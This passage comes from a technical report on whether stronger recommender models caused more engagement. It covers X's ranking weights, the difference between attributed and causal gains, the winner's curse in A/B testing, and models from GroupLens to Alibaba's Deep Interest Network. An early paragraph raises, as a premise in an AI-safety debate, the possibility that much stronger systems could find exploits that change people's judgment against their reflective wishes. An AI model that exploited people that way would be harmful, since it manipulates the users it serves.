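# Whether more capable recommender models have extracted more engagement

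## What recommenders optimize and how engagement gains are measured

A recommender is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for a particular person. Recommenders arrange the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the product lists of online shops, so they shape much of what billions of people see each day. Early recommenders, in the 1990s, compared people's ratings of things like news articles and music. Current ones are large neural networks that predict how a person will respond to each candidate item. Throughout that history, their builders have reported that better prediction makes people click more, watch longer and come back more often.

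Whether more capable recommender models have extracted more engagement, and how much of the growth in use they caused, is partly a commercial question, but the answer is also used as evidence in a debate about AI safety. If each stronger generation of models has increased engagement, systems much stronger than today's might find exploits, meaning inputs that change a person's behavior or judgment in a way the person would reject on reflection. That inference needs other premises too, but it starts from the record of engagement, which includes several kinds of numbers that look alike but measure different things. Interpreting them requires knowing what a recommender computes and how companies test changes to it.

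### One feed request

Meta (2023) described the pipeline behind Explore, the Instagram tab that shows people recommended posts. No large model could score the billions of posts in the pool in the time the tab takes to load, so the system narrows the pool in stages.

The first stage is retrieval, in which several sources each fetch hundreds of candidate posts. Some sources use simple rules, such as picking whatever is trending, and others use learned models. The main learned source is a "two-tower" network. One tower turns the company's data about the person into an embedding (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a post. Training moves the two embeddings close together when the person engaged with the post. Because the towers work separately, the system can compute post embeddings in advance and, at request time, look up the posts nearest to the person. But neither tower can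 use facts about the pair, such as how this person has responded to this author's posts before, and those facts are usually the most informative.

A light ranking model then cuts the thousands of candidates to about 100. Meta trains it to predict which posts the heavier model would rank highest. The heavier model does use facts about the pair, and it predicts the probability of each of several responses, such as a click, a like or a tap on "see less". A formula combines these probabilities into one score. Finally, rules remove or demote posts that may be harmful and prevent consecutive posts by the same author.

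X published the working code of its "For You" feed in August 2026, and it has the same basic structure. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code, the system responds to a request by gathering a few thousand candidate posts and making about 60 predictions for each. It then selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 replace any posts that later visibility checks remove.

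### The value function

The formula that turns predictions into an order is the value function. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

V(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that person u takes action 1 (say, a like) on item i, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that action. The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a sum of this kind, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper summarizes a workshop of people who had built such systems at seven large platforms.

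X's release included the weights for different user actions. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The following example applies these weights to two posts, with invented probabilities, that compete for the top place in one person's feed.

| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo: probability | Contribution | Quarrelsome political post: probability | Contribution |
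|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.093 | | 0.158 |

The political post ranks above the photo because of replies, even though the person is more than three times as likely to like the photo and twenty times as likely to report the political post.

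X's weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. When the code came out, people divided the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. Antipov relays that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect a post's score without a huge weight. Because a weight reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, the company's values can't be inferred from the weights alone.

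X's feed also lowers some posts' summed scores before ranking them. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%.

### Four senses of "maximize"

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a person takes on an item, which includes clicking, liking, sharing, commenting, and watching, with watching measured by duration. Retention measures whether people actively choose to use the platform at all, and companies count it in sessions or in daily or monthly active users. Time spent is the total number of minutes a person spends on an app or one part of it. It summarizes engagement but doesn't distinguish time the person enjoyed from time they regretted.

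Different measures of engagement can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by expected clicks alone and began ranking them by a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short run, so the change would have looked like a failure to anyone measuring engagement by clicks, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run.

The common statement that platforms maximize engagement has at least four meanings, which Cunningham and colleagues arrange by level. A company has topline goals, such as daily active users or revenue. Its teams have goals for the next six to twelve months and measure progress against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive the new features. To decide on a single feature, a team runs an A/B test, typically for one or two weeks, in which some randomly chosen users get the changed system and are compared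 with the rest. At each request, the software sorts posts by the value function.

The recommender itself maximizes only the value function. People pursue the other goals by using experiments to choose which recommender to run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a later workshop paper with experts from 15 platforms, puts the number of experiments at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for any platform with over 10 million monthly users. This selection is itself a form of optimization, so a company that tries thousands of variants and keeps the ones that raise engagement will probably get more engagement even if its models never get better at prediction.

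The levels are only loosely connected. Platforms want to know which value-function weights bring the most people back in the long run, but the 2024 workshop found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and ordinary usage data don't separate the effect of the feed from differences between people.

Short-term engagement gains can reverse, as a Facebook experiment shows. The company gave a random group of users a feed ranked without some of its usual quality terms, including those that push down clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown). After two years, it was less active. A team deciding on the first month's results would have picked the ranking that did worse on the company's own topline goal.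 Such reversals seem uncommon, though. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that published work overstates how common they are because they make interesting papers, and named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where they cluster.

### Offline metrics, launch gains, holdouts and growth

An offline metric scores a model's predictions against logged behavior, for instance by measuring how often the model ranks a post that a person clicked above one they ignored. The test is easy to run because it doesn't change anyone's feed. But the logs contain only responses to posts that an earlier system showed, and a better prediction affects the user only if it changes which posts rank near the top. Meta notes that tuning a system offline takes hours instead of weeks, but works only where offline and online metrics correlate strongly. Engineers have to establish that correlation for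 each system.

A launch gain is the difference in engagement that an A/B test measures between users who get a change and users who don't. The test assigns users at random, so if the difference is too large to be chance, the change caused it. This is much stronger evidence than an offline score, but it covers a short period and often only part of an app. If a new model adds 1% to the time people spend in one tab, and that tab accounts for a tenth of the app's total time, the gain for the app is 0.1%, or nothing if the extra minutes came from the main feed.

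A holdout difference compares people on the current system with people whom the company has kept on an older one for months or years. It is also causal, and it captures the combined effect of everything launched in between, but it can't separate the effects of individual launches. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the system being tested changes during many long-running experiments, since engineers keep revising the favored version and the algorithms keep learning from new data. If better ranking encourages people to post more, the holdout group sees those extra posts too, so the comparison misses that part of the benefit.

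Year-on-year growth has no comparison group. It compares a platform with its own past, so it may also reflect other changes during the year, such as new users, more video makers or the loss of a rival. Some of the best-known figures, including several that Meta has given investors, must be identified as either growth or test results before they can be used as evidence.

### Why fifty launches do not add up

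Suppose a company launches fifty changes in a year, each of which raised time spent by 0.2% in its A/B test. Compounded, these gains come to 1.002⁵⁰ ≈ 1.105, or about 10.5%. A holdout at the end of the year may well show a third of that, even if no one made a mistake.

Much of the overstatement in measured engagement gains comes from how companies select changes to launch. Every test result is the true effect plus noise, and companies launch the changes with good results, which favors those that noise made look better. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) traces it to using the same experiments both to choose launches and to estimate their effects. The bias grows with the noise and the launch threshold, and shrinks as true effects get larger. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across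 Many Weak Experiments* that simply adding up a company's past gains can give a severely biased total for this reason.

Suppose the true effects of all the ideas a company tests follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise in each test has standard deviation σ. The best estimate of an idea's true effect is then its measured effect times τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are both 0.1%, this factor is one half. The fifty launches, measured at 0.2% each, then have an estimated true effect of 0.1% each, which compounds to 5.1%.

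Effects also change with time. In a Pinterest test, badges (the small numbers on an app's icon) raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but by 2.5% in the long run. Most participants in the 2026 workshop considered such novelty effects common, but disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. If each gain in the example fades by a fifth, the total drops to 4.1%.

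The gains from separate launches also overlap. Spotify's glossary entry *Cumulative holdback evaluation* gives an illustrative example in which two features each add 2% in their own tests but only 1.5% together, because one partly undoes the other. Gains can also overlap when a later feature captures behavior that an earlier one has already changed. If overlap removes another quarter of the gain, each launch is worth 0.06%, which compounds to 3.0%.

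Those deductions are assumptions, and one of them can have the opposite sign. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures less than a third of the final effect. Adding up launch gains therefore probably overstates the total for clicks and minutes, where novelty and selection dominate, and might understate it for retention. Launch gains are a more reliable guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

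### Model, objective and content pool

Even a perfectly measured gain in engagement does not show what caused it. In the example of the photo and the political post, if the company lowers the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the photo scores 0.073 and the political post 0.038, so the photo moves above the political post. The model is no better than before; the company has changed the objective. If the weight instead stays at 5 and the model improves, it might predict more accurately that this person reads political quarrels but almost never joins in, and lower its estimate of the chance of a reply from 3% to 0.5%. The political post's score then falls to 0.033, and the photo again ranks first. The user would see the same feed in both cases, but only the better prediction makes the recommender a stronger optimizer.

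Platforms tend to adjust the weights in their objectives frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after Twitter's earlier release of code. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the newer releases by a user called Mick, gives five successive values for X's penalty on a predicted "not interested", from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. A comparison of X's engagement in those two months would therefore cover results under different objectives.

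The size of the content pool also matters, because the best of many items is better than the best of few. If the appeal of items to one person follows a bell curve, and the model's scores correlate with true appeal at ρ, then the top-scoring item out of n has an expected appeal ρ·m(n) standard deviations above the average item. Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.5 for 100 items and 3.9 for 10,000. With ρ at 0.5 and 100 items, the expected appeal is 1.25 standard deviations above average. A better model with ρ at 0.6 raises that to 1.5, while giving the old model 10,000 items raises it to 1.9.

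Real pools are messier than this, but the direction holds wherever a feed that showed only followed accounts opens up to everyone's posts. Meta describes matching tens of billions of pieces of content with nearly 3 billion people. The old model would have produced some of the engagement gained from such a change, but not all of it, because a weak model cannot search a pool that large effectively. An A/B test can separate the two parts of the gain if it changes only the ranking model and keeps the weights and candidates the same. A holdout usually cannot, because the people outside it receive every new model, weight and source of posts that the company launches in the meantime.

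## Collaborative filtering and the first measured gains, 1994 to 2012

The first recommenders to learn from many people's behavior used collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from other people's recorded tastes and needs no description of the items. Over about fifteen years, researchers and companies moved from comparing people, to comparing items, to a method called matrix factorization. During the same period, companies began to publish figures on how recommendations affected sales and viewing. Most of those figures count everything people bought or watched through recommendations, including what they would have bought or watched anyway, so the totals can be several times the increase that recommendations caused.

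### Neighbors among people and among items

In the early 1990s Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards, had more than 8,000 groups, and its readers complained about how much they had to sift through. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) described a remedy in *GroupLens*. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. To predict one reader's rating of a new article, a server first computed how closely that reader's past ratings had tracked each other reader's, as a correlation between −1 and 1. It then combined the other readers' ratings of the new article, using the correlations as weights:

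r̂(u, i) = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵤᵥ·(rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |wᵤᵥ|

Here r̄ᵤ is person u's average rating, rᵥᵢ is another person v's rating of item i, and wᵤᵥ is the correlation between their ratings. Suppose Ken, Meg and Lee all give 3 on average. Meg has always agreed with Ken (w = 1) and gives the article a 5. Lee has usually disagreed with Ken (w = −0.8), so Lee's rating of 2 raises the prediction for Ken. Ken's predicted rating is 3 + (1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1)/1.8, or about 4.6.

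There was little evidence that this helped anyone. Four people at the University of Minnesota tried an early version and said the predictions came to match their interests fairly well. Resnick and colleagues planned a larger trial to collect ratings, and deliberately put off asking whether people preferred reading with the filter. They planned to have everyone in that trial rate all the articles in a training set, to avoid judging one system on ratings of articles that another had recommended. Their software recorded how long people spent on each article but didn't use those times in its predictions.

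Comparing every customer with every other customer becomes slow in a large shop. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes a method that compares products instead. The system works out in advance which products the same customers tend to buy, then looks up the products linked to a customer's past purchases. The work done while the customer waits therefore does not grow with the number of customers or products.

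A common measure of similarity between two items divides the number of people who bought both by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer counts. If 1,000 people bought a pair of gloves, 400 bought a hat and 200 bought both, the similarity is 200/√(1,000 × 400), or 0.32. A bestseller with 100,000 buyers, 300 of whom also bought the gloves, scores 0.03. More glove buyers bought the bestseller than the hat, but mostly because it has so many buyers overall.

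Linden and colleagues wrote that people clicked on recommendations and bought from them at rates that "vastly exceed" those for banner advertisements and top-seller lists. They gave no figures, and the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because someone already looking at gloves is probably readier to buy than someone who happens to see a banner.

### Matrix factorization

Neighborhood methods struggle when two people have rated few of the same things, as is usual in a large catalog. Matrix factorization gets around this by giving each person and each item a short list of numbers, called factors, and learning them from all the ratings together. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the prediction as:

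r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ·pᵤ

μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the item tends to score above or below that average, and bᵤ is how generously or harshly the person tends to rate. The last term multiplies each of the item's factors in qᵢ by the person's matching factor in pᵤ and adds the results. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 higher, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people. The estimate is therefore 3.9 before the last term accounts for Joe's particular tastes.

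Suppose the example has two invented factors, the first resembling romance and the second quirkiness. *Titanic* has (1.0, −0.2) and Joe has (−0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, so the prediction falls to 3.3 stars. In practice, nobody labels the factors, and some have no obvious meaning.

Training looks for the numbers that minimize the squared error over all known ratings, plus a penalty:

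Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ(‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖² + bᵢ² + bᵤ²)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't fit a person's few ratings too closely. One training method goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts the factors to shrink each error. If Joe gives *Titanic* 4 stars, the error is 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, Joe's factors move to (−0.43, 0.49) and the film's to (0.965, −0.165), which raises the prediction to about 3.4. The two-tower networks behind Instagram's Explore tab still match people to posts in much this way.

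### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released more than 100 million ratings of about 17,000 films by about 500,000 anonymous customers. Teams had to predict about 3 million more ratings that Netflix kept secret. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, teams could submit predictions once a day and did not know which hidden ratings were in the quiz set and which were in the test set.

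The measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Cinematch scored 0.9514 and the target was 0.8563, a difference of less than a tenth of a star. More than 48,000 teams downloaded the data. For perhaps the first time, outsiders could watch recommender models improve on a fixed public scale. The table combines scores from Koren and colleagues with those in *Big & Personal* (2013) by Amatriain, an engineer at Netflix.

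| System | RMSE | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of neural network) alone | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Blend of those two | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 2007 progress prize, 107 algorithms | 0.871 | 8.43% |
| 2008 progress prize | 0.861 | 9.46% |
| Target | 0.8563 | 10% |

Two of the 107 algorithms in the 2007 entry achieved three quarters of the target, and the other 105 added about one more percentage point. Koren and colleagues found that adding factors reduced the error within each family of factor models, and that letting tastes and popularity change over time also reduced it. In 2009, larger models were already predicting better on a metric computed entirely offline.

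A seven-member team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won in 2009 by merging the work of rival teams into a blend of hundreds of models. According to HowStuffWorks, it submitted its entry 24 minutes before another team that had also reached 10%.

Netflix put two of the algorithms it had paid for, matrix factorization and the Boltzmann machine, into its live system after reworking them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to adapt as members added new ones. It never deployed the full winning ensemble because, according to Amatriain, the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, and the company's interest had by then moved beyond predicting ratings.

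Netflix evaluated the newer methods offline, according to the company's account quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million Challenge*. It decided against using the winning ensemble because of the engineering effort involved, without testing whether the ensemble would have made anyone watch more. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that the last few points of accuracy were worthless to the business.

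### Why better rating predictions need not raise viewing

There are better reasons to doubt that it would have. Correcting a prediction from 1.5 stars to 2 improves RMSE as much as correcting one from 4.5 to 5, but a film predicted to get 1.5 or 2 stars won't appear near the top of anyone's screen. Ratings are also noisy, since the same person may rate the same film differently on another day. Amatriain notes that this noise limits how accurate any model can be, and that the limit was fairly close to the contest's target.

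Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what people will choose to watch, which is what a home page has to predict. People rate a film after watching it, and someone who sincerely gives a long documentary five stars may still choose a sitcom after work. Amatriain points out that popularity is the obvious starting point for predicting what people will play. Predicted rating can then be added as another input, as in score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b, with the weights learned from what people chose.

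Zhong and colleagues (2018) later tested the difference in an 18-month field experiment on recommendations of related videos. Ranking the candidates by recency or by similarity to the video on screen, neither of which used information about the person, drew more clicks than ranking them by the person's predicted rating. The rating model may have predicted ratings well, but it was optimized for something other than the next click, so I would not read the result as a failure of the model.

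Netflix ran into the same problem in its own tests. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. One looked more relevant and included the original British version, but the other, which gave more weight to popularity, did better in an A/B test. Netflix relied heavily on offline scores to choose what to test, for lack of a better option, but found them less predictive of the test results than it would have liked.

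### Clicks at YouTube and hours at Netflix

*The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) reported one of the first large online comparisons. YouTube's method was close to Amazon's. It counted how often people watched two videos in the same session and used those counts to find each video's neighbors. The system then collected the neighbors of videos a person had watched or liked, ranked them by quality and by the person's tastes, and filtered the list for variety. Recommendations made this way performed at 207% of the level of the "Most Viewed" list, and recommendations accounted for about 60% of video clicks from the home page, according to the results that Greg Linden, the first author of the Amazon paper, quoted on his blog in 2011.

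The first number is evidence of better matching, because people were about twice as likely to click a video chosen for them as one chosen for everybody. It doesn't show that they watched any more, since a person who clicked a recommended video might otherwise have clicked a popular one or typed a search. YouTube itself demoted clicks as a measure in 2012.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of hours streamed, that search accounted for the rest, and that members used the home page to find what they watched in two of every three hours. They also thought that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, because fewer members canceled and it had fewer to replace. With 65 million members, that comes to at least $15 per member per year.

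The savings estimate is the more relevant of the two because it at least concerns the recommender's effect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that years of work on personalization had cut monthly cancellations by several percentage points. They don't show how they converted that reduction into a billion dollars, or what kind of service they were comparing with. They also say that even a 0.1-point change in retention required a very meaningful improvement. At that rate, a three-point cut would require about thirty successful launches, unless the early ones had much larger effects, and adding up the measured gains from successful launches tends to overstate the total because of the winner's curse. The figure is an informed guess by people with access to the experiments, who present it as what they "think".

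Netflix ran each experiment for two to six months and checked whether it increased use of the changed feature, total streaming and retention. Several changes a year improved all three. More often, total streaming rose without a detectable effect on retention. Even more often, only use of the changed feature rose, in some cases because it took viewing from other parts of the service.

### Attributed and incremental consumption

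The 80% figure measures attributed consumption, which is everything people reach through a recommendation. Incremental consumption is how much the total would fall without recommendations. Suppose someone watches 10 hours a week and starts 8 of them from recommendations, but would still watch 9 hours without them. The attributed share is 80% and the incremental share is 10%.

Attributed shares depend heavily on layout. If Netflix had filled its home page with the same popular titles for everyone, members would probably still have started most of their viewing there, because they see that page first. So the share can be high even with a poor model, and it can rise without a change to the model. Netflix gave a figure of 75% in a 2013 interview reposted on downes.ca and 80% two years later, but the increase is not evidence that its algorithms had improved.

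In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate the page views that Amazon's recommendations caused from those that would have happened anyway. They had nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people, in which about 30% of product page views came from recommendations. In their example, a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat, but may well have wanted a hat already and would have searched for one.

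To separate the two cases, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on a recommended product. A television appearance then brings 1,000 extra visitors, who make 30 extra clicks. Since interest in the recommended product hasn't otherwise changed, the recommendation presumably caused those 30 clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendation would account for only 3 of the 12 clicks from the usual 100 visits.

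Across more than 4,000 such jumps, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the recommendations caused about a quarter of the clicks on them. If the same share held for all of Amazon's recommendations, they would cause roughly 8% of page views instead of 30%. The researchers regard this estimate as an upper bound, because people would search harder if a site had no recommendations. But the products they studied were unusually popular, e-books were overrepresented, and every visitor saw the same lists. Personalized recommendations might cause a larger share of their clicks.

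Randomized experiments have found effects of similar size. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 test of 600,000 people on a Latin American shopping site. Those assigned to see recommendations had 5–9% more page views per person than those who were not. The University of Florida (2018) reported on a later study of nearly a million shopping sessions, in which total sales were 11% higher with recommendations than in a control group without them, although some less popular products sold worse.

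These gains are real and, for a shop, large. But they come from comparing recommendations with no recommendations, so they tell us little about the value of a better recommender. Measuring that requires comparing old and new models in the same slots. Economists have since estimated what Netflix would lose by going back to matrix factorization.

### The 35% claim about Amazon

The best-known number from this period is that 35% of Amazon's sales come from recommendations. It goes back at least to December 2006, when Linden quoted on his blog a sentence from the journalist Matt Marshall's article about a startup called Aggregate Knowledge: "Amazon says 35 percent of product sales result from recommendations." Marshall doesn't specify in that sentence who at Amazon supplied the number, what period it covers or what counts as a sale that "results" from a recommendation.

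In a post about recommendations that an online retailer's customers emailed to friends, the blog Purple Motes called the 35% figure an unsourced report. The post also quoted a comment from Linden that personalization was responsible for "well more than 20%" of sales in 2002. Linden had worked on the system, so his comment is better evidence, but he was recalling his figure from memory and did not define it. Later writers dropped the doubts; for example, in Goizueta Business School's *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit "buy"*, a professor of information systems states the 35% as fact.

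The 35% figure is believable as the share of Amazon's sales attributed to recommendations. It fits Linden's recollection and is close to the 30% of page views that Sharma and colleagues counted some years later. But it is probably several times higher than the share of sales that recommendations caused. If the one-in-four ratio for clicks also held for purchases, which nobody has shown, recommendations would have caused about 9% of Amazon's sales.

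## Deep and sequential models, 2013 to 2019

Matrix factorization learns its factors from a table of who rated or bought what. That table can't record search queries or the order of purchases. Between about 2013 and 2019, many companies moved to neural networks, which can use such information, and some reported sizable gains in live tests. Researchers also published many neural recommenders tested on public data, but when other researchers re-ran a sample of them, simple older methods often performed better.

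### YouTube's two networks

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the best-known system of the period, in which one network retrieved a few hundred candidate videos and a second ranked them.

Covington and colleagues treat retrieval as a classification problem. The classes are millions of videos, and the right answer is the video the person watched next. Each video has an embedding vᵢ, which the network learns. To describe the person, the network averages the embeddings of the videos they recently watched, adds information such as recent searches and location, and turns all of this into one vector, u. The predicted probability that the person watches video i next is:

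P(i) = exp(vᵢ·u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·u)

This formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Training raises the score of the video the person watched and lowers the scores of a sample of others. At request time the system needs only the highest scores, so it looks up the videos whose embeddings have the largest dot product with u.

Matrix factorization ends in the same dot product, but it learns the user vector u during training and keeps it until the next training run. YouTube's network computes u afresh from recent behavior, so someone who has just watched three videos about beekeeping gets a different u, and probably different candidates, without any retraining.

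The ranking network estimates how long the person will watch each candidate, using a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability p of a click, and therefore also the odds, p/(1 − p). Covington and colleagues weighted the training examples so that a video someone clicked counts in proportion to the time they watched it, and a video they ignored counts once.

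Suppose YouTube shows similar videos N times to similar people, who click k times and watch for T₁, …, Tₖ minutes. Training then looks for the p that minimizes:

−(T₁ + … + Tₖ)·log p − (N − k)·log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds:

p/(1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ)/(N − k)

The derivation in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) continues by dividing the top and bottom by N. The top becomes E[T], the average watch time per showing, with ignored videos counting as zero. The bottom becomes 1 − c, where c = k/N is the click rate:

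odds = E[T]/(1 − c) = E[T]·(1 + c + c² + …) ≈ E[T]

The last step works because the click rate is around 1%. If 1,000 showings bring 20 clicks of five minutes each, the true average is 0.1 minutes per showing and the odds are 100/980, or 0.102.

The small error favors videos with high click rates. If two videos each bring 0.1 minutes of watch time per showing, the one people click 1% of the time scores 0.101, and the one they click 10% of the time scores 0.111. In a full-screen feed, every video starts by itself, so the click rate c is close to 1 and the approximation is no longer accurate. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) notes that YouTube's method, which had become a leading one elsewhere, can't be applied directly to such feeds.

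Covington and colleagues call the improvements from deep learning "dramatic", but they give no percentage for the overall gain in watch time. YouTube's growth in those years doesn't show how large the gain was, because the company had also changed its objective. In 2012, YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, first in suggested videos in March and then in search in October. YouTube later disclosed that views fell by 20% as soon as watch time entered the recommendations, but it reported in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that total viewing time rose immediately.

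A new objective can increase engagement without a better model. Suppose a system predicts that 10% of people will click a video with a misleading thumbnail and watch for 20 seconds, and that 3% will click a documentary and watch for five minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, but ranking by expected watch time favors the documentary, which averages 9 seconds of viewing each time it is shown, compared with 2 for the misleading video. After YouTube switched its objective from clicks to watch time, watch time grew by about 50% a year, according to company figures in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. That growth reflects the new objective, the spread of smartphones and any improvements in the models.

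### Recurrent networks

YouTube's retrieval network averages a person's recent watches, so their order has no effect. Sequential models also use the order. *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2015) introduced GRU4Rec, which predicts the next click in a single visit to a site and doesn't need the visitor's identity.

GRU4Rec keeps a running summary of the visit, a list of numbers h, and updates it after each click:

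hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·h̃ₜ

The network computes h̃ₜ, a proposed new summary, from the latest item and the old summary. It also computes the gate zₜ, which lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the summary. A gate of 0.1, which might suit a stray click, keeps 90% of the old value, while a gate of 0.9 replaces most of it with the proposed one. The network then uses hₜ to score every item as a candidate for the next click.

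The original GRU4Rec was not clearly better than much older methods. Hidasi and Karatzoglou (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Top-k Gains for Session-based Recommendations*, compared it with a method that recommends items similar to the current one. On one set of video data, the simpler method placed the right next video in its top 20 in 52.0% of cases, against 50.5% for GRU4Rec. They then changed the training so that the network compared the right item with many more wrong ones and concentrated on the wrong ones it scored highest. This raised GRU4Rec's figure to 65.2% without changing the type of network.

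In a two-and-a-half-month test on a video portal, one group of visitors got the portal's existing, carefully tuned recommendations, and two groups got versions of the improved GRU4Rec. Watch time and the number of videos played were about 5% higher with GRU4Rec, and clicks were about 4% higher.

However, these figures are per recommendation request, and the portal makes one request for a whole queue of videos. A person who lets the queue play generates more watch time per request than one who opens each video directly, even if both watch for the same total time. GRU4Rec may therefore have raised total viewing by less than 5%. The two GRU4Rec versions also became more alike during the test, because each learned from people's responses to the other's recommendations.

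### Self-attention

A recurrent network must process a history one step at a time. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, avoided this with SASRec, which adapts the transformer, a network design from machine translation. Each item in the history produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To predict what follows the latest item, SASRec computes the dot product of that item's query with the key of every item so far, divides by √d (where d is the length of the vectors), and applies the softmax. The resulting shares are the weights in an average of the values:

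Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

If the history is a tent, a novel and a sleeping bag, and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 67%, 9% and 24%, so the prediction draws mostly on the camping gear. After two rounds of this weighting, with further layers in between, SASRec compares the result with each item's embedding using a dot product. It can process all positions in a history at once, and on the authors' hardware a pass through the training data took less than a tenth as long as it did for rival networks.

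Kang and McAuley tested SASRec only offline, on reviews and ratings from Amazon, the game shop Steam and the film-rating site MovieLens. For each person, the model ranked the item they chose next against 100 random items, and it succeeded if that item was in the top 10. On average across four data sets, SASRec succeeded 6.9% more often than the best competing method.

The order of the items contributed little to this. When Kang and McAuley removed the information about each item's position, a related accuracy score rose by 1% on one data set and fell by 1% to 4% on the others. When they gave the model only the latest item, the score fell by 11% to 18%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rest of the history. Even without positions, though, the latest item has a special role, because the model compares the others with it. The dates in these data are also those of reviews and ratings,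 which may not match the order in which people bought or watched things.

### Alibaba's Deep Interest Network

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, applied attention to advertising at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. The company's earlier neural model added up the embeddings of everything a shopper had viewed and used the same total for every advertisement. The Deep Interest Network, or DIN, computes a separate summary of the shopper for each advertisement A:

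v(A) = Σⱼ a(eⱼ, v_A)·eⱼ

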